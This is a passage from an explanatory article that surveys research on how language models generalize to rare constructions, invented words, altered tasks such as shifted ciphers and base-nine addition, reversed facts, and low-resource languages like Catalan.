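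Variety in the direct examples also helped. The researchers divided the examples into two halves, one with many different words in each position and one in which a few words recurred, as in "a great many years". Models trained on the more varied half generally gave higher scores to new examples. This makes sense, because seeing only "great" in that position gives a model less evidence that "beautiful" can appear there too.

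Even the models that had never seen the construction gave lower scores to phrases like "a blue five pencils", which people also dislike. But Misra and Mahowald's results are only about form, because they did not test whether the models could interpret any of these phrases.

### Fifteen other constructions

A result for one construction may not hold for others. Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to 15 constructions in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*. They made 15 filtered versions of a corpus of 3.05 million sentences from English Wikipedia, then cut these and the full version to 2.4 million sentences each. They trained five transformers, the type of network that GPT-3 uses, and five LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, on each of the 16 versions, for a total of 160 models with about 67 or 68 million parameters each.

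One filter removed sentences whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". These sentences are difficult because the verb has to agree with "sketch", even though "lights" is next to it. A model could still learn from simpler sentences that verbs agree with their subjects, and could still see phrases like "a sketch of lights" after the verb. The filter removed 18.5% of the sentences because it was designed to remove too many rather than too few.

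The test was BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model has to give the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, so guessing gives 50%. These are three of the results:

| Construction removed | Transformer, before and after | LSTM, drop |
|---|---|---|
| Subject with a prepositional phrase | 82% to 74% | 23 points |
| "Ever" or "any" after "only" ("Only Bill would ever complain") | 92% to 63% | 7 points |
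| "She" or "herself" as a subject ("Tara thinks that she sounded like Wayne") | 100% to 100% | none |

On average, removing a construction lowered accuracy on it by 4.6 points for the transformers and 5.4 for the LSTMs. The transformers still got 68.8% right. They predicted ordinary text better than the LSTMs, with a perplexity of 47 compared with 54, but were not significantly better at handling the missing constructions.

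A small drop is not always evidence of generalization. The transformers trained on all the text got only 37% right on questions such as "Should I ever join?", so they were already failing without the filter. Three of the filters also removed a construction only when it contained words from the test. Models could still train on passives with other verbs, for example, and only had to extend the pattern to new verbs. Still, accuracy stayed well above chance in many cases where the models had no direct examples.

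#### Which sentences help

Patil and colleagues established that indirect evidence exists, but they didn't identify it. Misra and Mahowald had to guess which phrases might matter and test each guess. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, let a calculation pick the sentences instead. It estimates how much the loss on a set of test pairs would change if one sentence were missing from the training text:

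change ≈ (1/N) × qᵀ H⁻¹ g

N is the number of training sentences. The list g shows how the loss on the training sentence changes with each parameter, and q shows the same for the test pairs. The matrix H accounts for how the parameters interact. The result is large when adjusting the parameters to predict the training sentence also helps the model choose the grammatical member of each pair.

The researchers used the same fifteen constructions, Wikipedia text and type of transformer. For each construction, they set aside the direct examples, picked the 60,000 most influential sentences from the rest and trained a new model without them. For every construction and in all five models they started from, this lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 points, with a median of about 12. The influential sentences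 were also fairly specific to their construction, since removing the ones picked for a different construction lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points.

The words a training sentence shared with the test pairs explained little of its influence, and shared structure explained more. One test sentence began "A lot of patients who can sell some couch", and the model had to choose "themselves" over "itself" at the end. An influential training sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves". In both sentences "themselves" refers to the subject, though the training sentence has no relative clause like "who can sell some couch".

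For the five constructions with enough direct examples, removing 60,000 of those examples hurt performance less than removing the indirect evidence. The comparison is not quite fair, because Dai and colleagues picked the direct examples at random and the indirect ones for their influence. The largest losses also tended to be on constructions that the models had barely learned. For those constructions, the influential sentences may have taught the models habits that suit BLiMP's templates more than they taught grammar.

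These are all small models trained on English. Indirect evidence also isn't always enough. Dai and colleagues cite several studies in which models failed to generalize, and they describe the generalization that Oba and colleagues found as weak.

### Nonsense sentences and invented words

Researchers can also take away familiar examples by changing the test. A model can easily get agreement right in "The dogs playing in the neighborhood park bark" without grammar, because dogs bark and parks don't. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) explains how Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues removed this clue in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018). They replaced the content words with random words of the same grammatical kind. The example becomes "The ideas rowing in the lamp economy", and the model has to choose between "bark" and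 "barks".

The recurrent networks did worse on the nonsense sentences than on the original ones, but the drop was smaller than one would expect if they had relied only on meaning or familiar word sequences. They must have learned something about sentence structure, though the drop suggests that they also used those other clues.

The wug test uses words that don't exist. The original 1958 version showed children a creature called a wug and asked what two of them were called. A child who answered "wugs" could not have memorized the word. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek and Grok 3, on a written version in English, Spanish, Catalan and Greek. The English items described a "sottle" that appeared in a garden and was joined by another. The study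 also tested 40 native speakers of each language.

The models formed plurals about as accurately as people. They did better in English and Spanish than in Catalan and Greek. Pantelidou and colleagues attribute this difference to the amount of training text rather than the complexity of the grammar. But English and Spanish are also the two simpler languages by the researchers' measure, so only the order of the scores within each pair can distinguish the two explanations. The researchers also had to use the number of speakers as a stand-in for the amount of training text.

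#### Learning a word or a label from the prompt

A wug test gives the model a new word with almost no meaning, but Brown and colleagues also gave GPT-3 a definition. They told it that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 wrote about people who "screeghed at each other for several minutes" and then went out for ice cream. The spelling is odd, but the past tense is in the right place and the sentence fits a fight with toy swords. The researchers showed only a handful of such examples and gave no score, so these only illustrate the ability.

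GPT-3 can use the new word largely because the definition connects it to "swing" and "sword", which appeared many times in its training data, whereas a word in Linear A comes without a definition.

For the Stanford blog post *Extrapolating to Unnatural Language Processing with GPT-3's In-context Learning* (2021), Frieda Rong gave GPT-3 a prompt that labelled sports as animals, vegetables as sports and animals as vegetables. GPT-3 labelled new words the same way, so it was following the examples in the prompt and not just the usual meanings of the labels.

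Rong's task is easier than it looks because GPT-3 had already learned in pretraining that hockey and golf belong together. The prompt only had to show which label went with which group, and three labels can be matched to three groups in just six ways. Learning the groups themselves from a few dozen unfamiliar words would be much harder.

### Rules and analogies

"Sottles" could come from a rule, such as "add -s to form a plural", or from an analogy with "bottles". A rule applies equally to every word that meets its conditions, however unusual, while an analogy depends on which stored words are most like the new one. Pantelidou and colleagues made their invented words by changing the first consonant of real ones, so there was always a similar real word to copy.

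Rules and analogy often give the same answer, but not always. *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an invented verb, "spling". The regular rule makes its past tense "splinged", but many English speakers prefer "splang", by analogy with "sang" and "rang".

The researchers' own experiment tested how GPT-J forms nouns from adjectives. Adjectives in "-able" usually take "-ity" (availability) and those in "-ish" take "-ness" (selfishness), while those in "-ive" and "-ous" can take either. The researchers invented 50 adjectives with each ending and checked that neither the adjectives nor their possible nouns occurred in the Pile, GPT-J's training data. They compared GPT-J's choices with those of two much simpler programs that had learned from adjectives and nouns in the same data.

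One program infers rules and applies the most reliable rule that fits. The other stores examples and adds up how similar they are to the new word:

score of "-ness" = sum of similarity(new word, stored word) over stored words that take "-ness"

It does the same for "-ity" and picks the ending with the higher score. One version of each program counted each different word once, and the other counted every occurrence.

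The predictions can differ, as they do for the invented adjective "pepulative". The most reliable rule for adjectives in "-tive" gives "pepulativity". Real adjectives in "-lative" form 88 nouns with "-ity" and 27 with "-ness", so the analogy program also chooses "-ity" if it counts each word once. But "manipulative" closely resembles "pepulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the Pile, compared with 26 for "manipulativity". If the program counts every occurrence, these and similar words lead it to choose "pepulativeness", which GPT-J also chose.

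Here is how often each program made the same choice as GPT-J:

| Ending | Rules, each word once | Rules, every occurrence | Analogy, each word once | Analogy, every occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89% | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| -ish | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| -ive | 66% | 66% | 62% | 69% |
| -ous | 66% | 61% | 61% | 70% |

The regular endings don't favor one account over another. On the variable endings, the analogy model that counts every occurrence of a word fits GPT-J best, but only by a small margin. For "-ive", its lead over the better rule program was not statistically significant, and its predictions differed from GPT-J's on nearly a third of the words.

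Hofmann and colleagues also argue from real words. If a speaker forms "selfishness" by applying a rule for "-ish", there is no need to store the word, so how often it occurs shouldn't matter. In the 2024 preprint of their paper, they report that GPT-J was more confident about common nouns than rare ones with all ten endings they examined, even the most regular. They conclude that GPT-J doesn't form any of these nouns by rule.

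That conclusion seems too strong. The effect of frequency is good evidence that GPT-J stores many regular nouns, but a model could store common nouns and also have a rule for new ones. The results are evidence against GPT-J using only rules.

#### How people differ

People probably use analogy for these nouns too, but unlike the language models, they seem to count each word once, however often it occurs. Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 native speakers to choose between the two noun forms of each invented adjective. The analogy program that counted each word once came closest to the majority's choices, matching 76% of them for "-ive" and 64% for "-ous". GPT-J matched 63% and 50%, and GPT-4 only 44% and 40%.

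So the newer model was less like people on this task, and both models relied too much on how often particular words occur. A sentence can still be intelligible despite this, since readers would understand "pepulativity" as easily as "pepulativeness". But a model can give a fluent answer to a new case for a different reason than a person would, and the difference appears only when common examples and the general pattern suggest different answers.

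### Tests of recombination

A person who learns the invented verb "to dax" immediately understands "dax twice" and "dax and sing". *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) introduced a test of this ability called SCAN, in which a network learns to translate commands into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. When the researchers randomly split the commands into training and test sets, recurrent networks got over 99% of the test commands right. But when the training set included "jump" only on its own and the other verbs in many combinations, the networks got about 1% of the new commands with "jump" right.

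Kim and Linzen (2020) found a similar gap with *COGS*, a test in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. For example, a noun might appear only as a subject in training but as an object in the test. Accuracy was 96% to 99% on sentences like those in training and 16% to 35% on the new combinations.

Both tests are now mainly of historical interest, because these networks learned only from the small artificial training sets. Zhou and colleagues, in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), had a descendant of GPT-3 break each SCAN command into simpler ones and solve them in order. With 14 examples in the prompt, it got at least 99% right, even on commands longer than the examples. Its pretraining text presumably contained many uses of words like "twice", and the prompt showed it how to divide up the problem.

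Pretraining also makes such tests harder to interpret. A noun that appears only as a subject in the COGS training set will have appeared as an object many times in the web text used for pretraining. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022) replaced such words with invented strings, and the accuracy of T5, a pretrained model from Google, fell below earlier results. Some of T5's apparent ability to recombine words therefore depended on those words appearing in its pretraining data.

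#### Syntax from examples in the prompt

*In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller et al., 2023) tested whether models could pick up a grammatical rule from a prompt. One task was to turn statements into questions, such as "The dog can swim" into "Can the dog swim?" This example fits two rules, one that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and one that moves the main clause's auxiliary. Only the second rule works for "The dog that has barked can swim", because the first produces "Has the dog that barked can swim?"

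The researchers compared models from the GPT, PaLM and Llama 2 families and found large differences in how well they generalized to sentences of the second kind. The mix of text in pretraining and the type of later training explained more of these differences than model size did. Models trained on computer code did better and gained more from writing out their reasoning.

Code may help because its brackets and nested commands make structure explicit. But this comparison used finished models, which differ in many ways besides how much code they were trained on. A better test would be to train two models on data that differs only in the amount of code, for the same reason that removing "a beautiful five days" from the training data is better than searching for it.

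### Asking GPT-3 whether a sentence is grammatical

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) judged GPT-3's grammar much less favourably in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy, absence of response stability, and a yes-response bias*. They asked ChatGPT and two later versions of GPT-3 whether sentences were grammatically correct. The sentences tested less common points of grammar, including clauses nested inside one another. The models were often wrong, tended to answer yes, and changed their answers when the researchers repeated the question.

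Jennifer Hu, Kyle Mahowald and colleagues replied in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024). Using the same sentences, they compared the probabilities that the two GPT-3 versions gave to the grammatical and ungrammatical ones, as researchers do with BLiMP. By this measure, the models were right nearly every time except on the nested clauses, where people also did little better than chance.

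The two results are compatible because a model can give the right sentence a higher probability without being able to answer a question about it, much as many people speak correctly but can't explain the grammar. The probabilities are more relevant for predicting how GPT-3 will continue a new sentence, because it uses them to write. The unstable answers matter more to someone who wants to use the model to judge grammar.

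## Ordinary-looking tasks on which models fail

A request can use only common words and still ask for something that rarely appears in the training text. A patient child could follow the instruction "Decode this message by moving each letter back two places in the alphabet." GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 successor to GPT-3, decoded only 2% of such messages correctly, but 76% when the shift was three places.

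McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) report these figures in *Embers of Autoregression*. They argue that a model trained to predict internet text should do best on tasks that are common in that text. It should also do better when the correct answer is likely text, even if the task is mechanical and the answer doesn't depend on likelihood.

### One cipher with different shifts

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "owl" becomes "bjy". The decoding method is the same for every shift. McCoy and colleagues told the model which shift to undo, showed it one example and asked it to decode 100 sentences from a news site.

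GPT-4 got 82% right with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. It got less than 3% right with each of the other 22 shifts. The three successful shifts are also the most common ones in C4, a large collection of web text. Textbooks often use a shift of 1 as an example, Julius Caesar used 3, and people on message boards use 13 by convention. Difficulty can't explain the pattern, because a shift of 2 is surely no harder than a shift of 3. Frequency explains only part of it. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3, perhaps because its own training data had a different mix of documents.

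The researchers found similar gaps between common and rare versions of other tasks:

| Task for GPT-4 | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Put a sentence into Pig Latin | Usual ending "-ay": 39% | Invented ending "-uv": 13% |
| Make a word out of a list of words | First letters: 76% | Second letters: 3% |
| Do a calculation | Multiply by 9/5 and add 32: 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31: 0% |
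| Sort a list of words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse alphabetical order: 32% |

The common calculation converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Some of the rare versions may be harder in themselves, since finding a word's second letter could take more work than finding its first. Sorting partly tests this. Alphabetical order appears in C4 about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order appear about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so sorting backwards was not much harder in itself, at least with numbers.

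### When the right answer is an unlikely sentence

McCoy and colleagues also kept the shift at 13 and changed the sentences. One of the originals was "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They swapped in less likely words to get "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", then shuffled most of the words to get a third version that isn't English. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones.

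In another test, researchers changed one word so that the sentence was still grammatical but odd. On these sentences, GPT-4 wrote the ordinary word more often than the correct one. For example, it wrote "own" when the correct answer ended in "a bridge of their owl", and it replaced "otters" with "others" in a plan to collaborate with otters.

The researchers explain this as a balance between two kinds of evidence, which Bayes' rule combines:

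P(answer | coded text) is proportional to P(coded text | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well the answer fits the coded letters, and the second measures how likely the answer is as English. Suppose a model has learned the cipher only roughly, so that "bjy" fits "owl" 20 times better than it fits "own". If "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" after "a bridge of their", then "own" is the more likely answer overall, by 50 to 1. If the model had learned the cipher well, "bjy" might fit "owl" 100,000 times better than "own", and "owl" would then be more likely by 100 to 1.

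When a model has hardly learned a shift, the coded text has little influence on the output, which may be text that would be likely anyway. When asked to undo a shift of 10, GPT-4 once answered with the opening of "To be or not to be". The same tendency to produce likely text helps a model correct typing errors and lets GPT-3 continue the sentence about the beekeeper sensibly. It does harm only when the task requires an exact answer that is unlikely.

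### Addition in base nine

Changing one convention can also make a task unfamiliar. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) altered a rule in each of 11 tasks that models do fairly well. One of the new tasks was to add two-digit numbers in bases other than ten.

In base nine, the digits run from 0 to 8 and the second column counts nines instead of tens. To add 27 and 35:

1. Add 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three. Write 3 and carry 1.
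2. Add 2, 3 and the carried 1 to get 6.

The answer in base nine is 63, whereas adding the same digits in base ten gives 62. The procedure is the one children learn at school, except that digits carry at nine instead of ten. If GPT-4 had learned a general procedure for addition, it should have been able to make that adjustment.

Wu and colleagues first checked that the model understood the instruction by asking it to count. In base nine, for example, the number after 18 is 20. Then they gave it 1,000 additions in each base, with and without the phrase "Let's think step by step". They also tried putting 16 worked examples in the prompt. GPT-4 got these percentages right:

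| Base | Counting check | Direct answer | Step by step | Step by step, with 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 90.0 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 91.0 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 100.0 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 could count in base nine but usually failed to add in it. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but rarer. The worked examples improved its results considerably. Sixteen examples cannot contain the answers to 1,000 problems, so they must have helped GPT-4 apply a method. But Wu and colleagues note that the gains were levelling off by 16 examples, so adding more would probably not have closed the gap in base nine.

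Another of their tasks is closer to the problem of an unfamiliar language. They asked GPT-4 to identify the main verb and subject of English sentences, both in normal order and rearranged as if English had a different basic word order, such as "had just opened its doors japan to the world". When it answered directly, accuracy fell from 88% in the normal order to between 63% and 68% in the five other orders. Every word was familiar and the instruction explained the new order, but word order no longer marked the subject in the usual way.

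GPT-4 was usually well above chance on the altered tasks, and it tended to do well on the normal and altered versions under the same conditions. These comparisons therefore do not show that it had only memorized answers. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and recitation coexist. They also acknowledge that an altered task may be harder in itself. For example, base eleven has an extra digit, and sums in base nine are slightly longer on average. People would probably slow down on the altered tasks too, although the researchers expect that they would succeed with enough time.

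### Analogies and the order of the alphabet

The same question arises over a claim that GPT-3 can reason by analogy. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) tested a late version of GPT-3 on problems such as "if 'a b c d' becomes 'a b c e', what does 'i j k l' become?" The last letter moves one place along the alphabet, so the answer is "i j k m". Harder problems required adapting the rule, for instance to a reversed sequence or one made of doubled letters.

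GPT-3 did better overall than 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Its odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times theirs, so on a problem that half the students solved, it would have had about a 64% chance of solving it. It also had difficulty with the same kinds of problem. Webb and colleagues got a similar result with grids of digits they had designed themselves, so the answers could not have been in the model's training data. The best student, however, solved every grid problem.

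The results on the grids are hard to dismiss as recall. The letter problems are more open to doubt because they depend on the order of the alphabet, which must be one of the most common sequences in the training text. A model that knows that "m" follows "l" may need only a little reasoning to finish the pattern. Critics have therefore used altered alphabets, which keep the same analogy but make the familiar order useless. For example, if the alphabet begins g, r, a, m, k, o and "g r a m" becomes "g r a k", then "r a m k" should become "r a m o".

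A low score on such problems would be hard to interpret, because the solver might recognize the analogy but make a mistake in finding "k" in an unfamiliar list and reading off the next letter. One could check by separately asking the model which letter follows "k", as Wu and colleagues did with counting. If the model answers correctly but still fails the analogy, the failure counts against Webb and colleagues' claim. If it can solve the problems when given a reliable way to look up letters, the failure was probably in the lookup.

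### Facts learned in one direction

A model that has learned a fact sometimes can't produce it when a question puts it the other way round. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further on a small set of texts) on statements about invented people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings, with the description and the name always in the same order.

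GPT-3 was trained on some facts that gave a description before a name. It named the right person 96.7% of the time when the question gave the description, as in "Who is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'?", but was right only 0.1% of the time when it had to give the description from the name. For other facts, which gave the name first in training, GPT-3 was asked for the name from the description, and it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the set. More data, other model sizes and extra examples of facts in both orders did not help.

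The training objective makes this less surprising. Learning to predict "Uriah Hawthorne" after "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is" makes the name more likely after the description, but doesn't require the model to predict the description after the name. English text often states facts in both orders, so a model could in principle have learned the general pattern, but in these experiments GPT-3 didn't apply it to new facts.

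The failure disappears when the fact is in the prompt. If a user writes "A is B" and then asks about B, a model such as GPT-4 can answer A. So these models can follow the logic, but they have difficulty retrieving a fact that they learned in the other direction.

Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-4 for the same effect using facts about real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when asked for the famous child of each parent it had identified, it succeeded only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows what the training data contained, and GPT-4's later training may have discouraged answers about private individuals. However, Llama-1 models without such training showed the same pattern.

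Changing how a model learns can reduce the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards while keeping names and similar phrases intact. These models did far better on reversed questions than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal test, while Llama scored 0%. The failure therefore comes from a particular way of training, not from neural networks in general. Because of this failure, finding a fact in the training data is not enough to conclude that a model can use it.

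### Words spelled backwards

Most English speakers can finish this line once they see how it works:

*ehT niar ni niapS syats ylniam ni eht*

Each word is spelled backwards, so the missing word is "nialp", from "The rain in Spain stays mainly in the plain". GPT-3 can finish the line when it is spelled normally. Given the backwards version, a later GPT-3 model called text-davinci-002 continued with "teg dluoc I" ("get could I"), then kept repeating backwards spellings of phrases like "rain in the". It reproduced the backwards spelling but could not continue the sentence.

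One objection to this test is that a person would probably produce nonsense too if they had to start typing at once, with about a second for each piece of a word. GPT-3 works under a similar constraint because it performs a fixed amount of computation for each token. However, people can decide to stop and think, and GPT-3 could not do that here. The failure shows a limitation of the system in this set-up, but not that the model lacked the knowledge or could not have used it in smaller steps.

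Smaller steps helped GPT-3 reverse single words. One prompt showed it how to reverse "alphabet" by separating the letters, numbering them, listing them from the highest number to the lowest and joining them again, and GPT-3 could follow this method. When someone tried a similar approach on the whole line about Spain, GPT-3 still got it wrong.

#### Tokens instead of letters

The other part is tokenization, which splits text into tokens. "Plain" may be a single token, while "nialp" might be split into "n", "ial" and "p", and the model does not receive the letters inside these tokens separately. To reverse "plain", it must have learned how that token is spelled, then reverse the letters and find tokens that spell the result. A person looking at the page only has to reverse the letters.

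An informal experiment with GPT-Neo, a small open model with 125 million parameters, shows how much the encoding can matter. The model did not learn to reverse a string even after long training on strings of letters followed by their reversals. When the training strings had a number beside each letter, it learned the pattern straight away. The numbers indicated which letter to copy next, so the model no longer had to compute how far back to look.

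Morse code combines several of these difficulties. Text-davinci-002 could recite the code for every letter, but when asked to put a sentence into Morse, it often produced garbled versions of "I CAUGHT THE FISH". Nobody seems to know where the phrase came from. When prompted to split the sentence into letters and then code each one, the model got all but one letter of "What is your name" right. Most of the original failure was therefore not due to ignorance of Morse, unlike a failure to read Linear A.

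Tokenization is sometimes an inadequate explanation for these failures. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that are single tokens, and it got 99.9% right, so the spellings were available to it. Tokenization is even less likely to explain the gap between a shift of two and a shift of three, because both turn English into strings of letters that the tokenizer must split into unusual pieces.

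A single failure does not reveal which of these problems caused it, so one has to change the test and see what happens:

| Change to the test | What an improvement suggests |
|---|---|
| Put spaces or numbers between the letters | The encoding was part of the problem |
| Let the model write out its working | It needed more computation than one token allows |
| Put the relevant fact in the prompt | It could use the fact but not retrieve it |
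| Add worked examples | It could carry out the method but had not chosen it |

If none of these helps, the model probably lacks the ability, although a better prompt might still bring it out. The categories can overlap, since writing a word out letter by letter is both a working step and a better encoding.

### Models trained to write out their working

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, having used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering. o1 was an early test of how much working through a problem in steps can help. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave o1 some of the tests they had used on earlier models.

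The gap between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared with o1. For instance, it made words out of first letters 100% of the time and out of second letters 99.9% of the time, while GPT-4 had scored 3% on second letters. This suggests that GPT-4 failed on second letters largely because it lacked working steps.

Near-perfect scores can hide differences, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", so that sorting depended on later letters, o1 did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It decoded ciphers with shifts of 13 and 12 about equally well when the answer was a likely sentence, but did better with 13 when the answer was less likely. It also generated far more tokens of hidden working for second letters than for first letters, which suggests difficulty that accuracy scores alone would not show.

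The likelihood of the answer still mattered a lot. On the shift cipher, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons. The model generates its reasoning by predicting tokens, so each step may be biased towards likely text. It may also favour a line of reasoning because its answer looks plausible, which would be a mistake when the correct answer is an unlikely sentence.

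### Reasoning steps on new combinations

Writing out its working helps a model only if the steps are right, and the model has to learn those steps from somewhere. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested whether models can reason step by step about problems unlike those in their training data. The researchers trained models from scratch on letter-string puzzles, so they knew exactly what each model's training data contained.

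The main puzzles used two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each puzzle applied two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string as well as the answer.

A model got 100% right on combinations it had seen in training. Researchers then trained a model on three combinations (replace twice, replace then move, move then replace) and tested it on the fourth, move twice. This model got 0.01% right, although it always wrote the first step correctly. In training, a "move" in the first step had always been followed by a "replace" in the second, so the model presumably replaced the letters in the second step of the test too.

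Another test produced the opposite error, showing that a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound working. A model trained only on "replace then move" had to do "move then replace". It got every answer right, although its working was always wrong. Both orders give the same result (APPLE becomes CCYRN either way), and the model seems to have kept using the order it knew.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a bound like the earlier one for text from another source:

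test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B × √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

B is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The distance Δ runs from 0, when the training and test problems have the same distribution, to 1, when they have nothing in common. Once Δ reaches 1/2, the middle term is at least B, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. Like the earlier bound, this one covers only the worst case, so the claim of a mirage depends on the experiments.

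Those experiments show that a model can write convincing steps without having learned the operations behind them. They are weaker evidence about large models, because the models trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, less than a fiftieth of the size of GPT-3. A model that sees only three kinds of puzzle can also do perfectly in training by learning three routines, so its training does little to favor learning what "move" means in general. Pretraining on varied text favors reusable operations much more, and a descendant of GPT-3 did combine SCAN commands correctly with 14 examples in its prompt.

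The researchers also fine-tuned two pretrained models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, and report that the general pattern held. But they found that a little training on the unseen kinds of puzzle, about 0.015% of that data, was generally enough for a model to adapt quickly, probably because it already had most of what it needed for the task.

These scores don't show how well models from 2026 perform. The o1 preview is two years old, and GPT-4 is older. Models also improved greatly during 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, which tests unfamiliar rules too. Models that can run code can decode a cipher with a program, which is as reliable for shifting letters by two places as by three. To find out whether the likelihood of an answer still affects these models, researchers would have to turn off code execution and make the tasks hard enough to cause errors, as McCoy and colleagues had to do with o1.

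## Known languages that are rare in or absent from the training data

Nobody can translate Linear A, so a model's failure to translate it reveals little about the model. Languages that people speak but seldom write online are a better test, because a speaker or linguist can check the model's answers. A failure then suggests that the training data or prompt lacked necessary information, or that the model couldn't use the information it had. These languages also range from fairly rare to almost absent in the training data, so researchers can see how performance changes as the amount of training text decreases.

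### GPT-3 in Catalan

Catalan accounted for about 0.018% of the words in GPT-3's training data. *On the Multilingual Capabilities of Very Large-Scale English Language Models* (Armengol-Estapé, de Gibert Bonet and Melero, 2021) puts this at around 35 million words. Developers normally train a language model on far more text, but a person reading 250 words a minute would need over 2,300 hours to read this much.

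To test GPT-3's writing in Catalan, researchers gave it 20 headlines from a Catalan news service and took 60 sentences from the text it produced. They mixed these with 60 sentences from real news, and nine people rated each sentence from 1 to 5 for fluency and correctness. GPT-3's sentences averaged 3.83 and the real ones 4.49. A Google search found no exact matches for GPT-3's sentences, so it probably hadn't copied them. Given a headline about Valencia, it wrote in the Valencian variety of Catalan. But 13% of its sentences scored 2 or less, while none of the real ones scored that low. These low-scoring sentences contained gibberish, often a mixture of Catalan and English.

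GPT-3 did less well at answering questions about a Catalan paragraph. Its answers scored 38 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answers. Two much smaller models scored 67, but they had trained on Catalan questions, while GPT-3 had no examples. Smaller versions of GPT-3 scored 5, 10 and 17. Brown and colleagues likewise found that translation improved steadily with model size in every language pair they tested.

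The four versions presumably learned from the same Catalan text, so the larger ones must have made better use of it or of text in other languages. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues credit transfer from English. Some of the transfer probably came from Spanish, French and Italian, which are much closer to Catalan, but the experiment can't separate the effects of these languages from that of English.

### Foreign text in "English" collections

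Models trained on supposedly English text may have seen other languages, which casts doubt on some researchers' claims that these models can work in languages they have never seen. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, checked six supposedly English collections with a program that identifies the language of each line. They estimated that the collections contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of other languages, so even a collection that is over 99% English can contain hundreds of millions of them.

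The program made mistakes, so the researchers read 200 of the flagged lines from each collection. In one collection of stories, over a quarter of these lines were English, often snippets of dialogue. Most of the flagged lines across the collections were entirely in another language. A few contained a foreign word or sentence beside its English translation, which is especially useful to a model learning to translate.

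Blevins and Zettlemoyer then tested models trained on these collections in about 50 languages. RoBERTa, a 2019 model from Facebook, predicted text better in languages that had more text in its training data, with a correlation of about 0.67. Its performance correlated less strongly, at about 0.33, with how similar a language's grammar is to English. For two other models, BERT and T5, the effect of the amount of text was less clear. They think this is partly because those models replace some unfamiliar characters with a single "unknown" token, so the models can't learn from the original text.

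The correlation doesn't prove that the hidden text caused the success. The researchers acknowledge that proving this would require retraining the models on text that is certainly all English, which is almost impossible to collect at that scale. But their results mean that a good score in French or Catalan is not evidence that a model learned the language without seeing it in training.

### Five words in 1,419 language varieties

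Most languages have far less text online than Catalan. In 2023, Nguyen and Anderson, in *Do All Minority Languages Look the Same to GPT-3?*, tested a later GPT-3 model, text-davinci-002, on the words for "eye", "fire", "sun", "moon" and "water" in 1,419 languages and dialects. These are the numbers of varieties in which it got none or all of the five words right:

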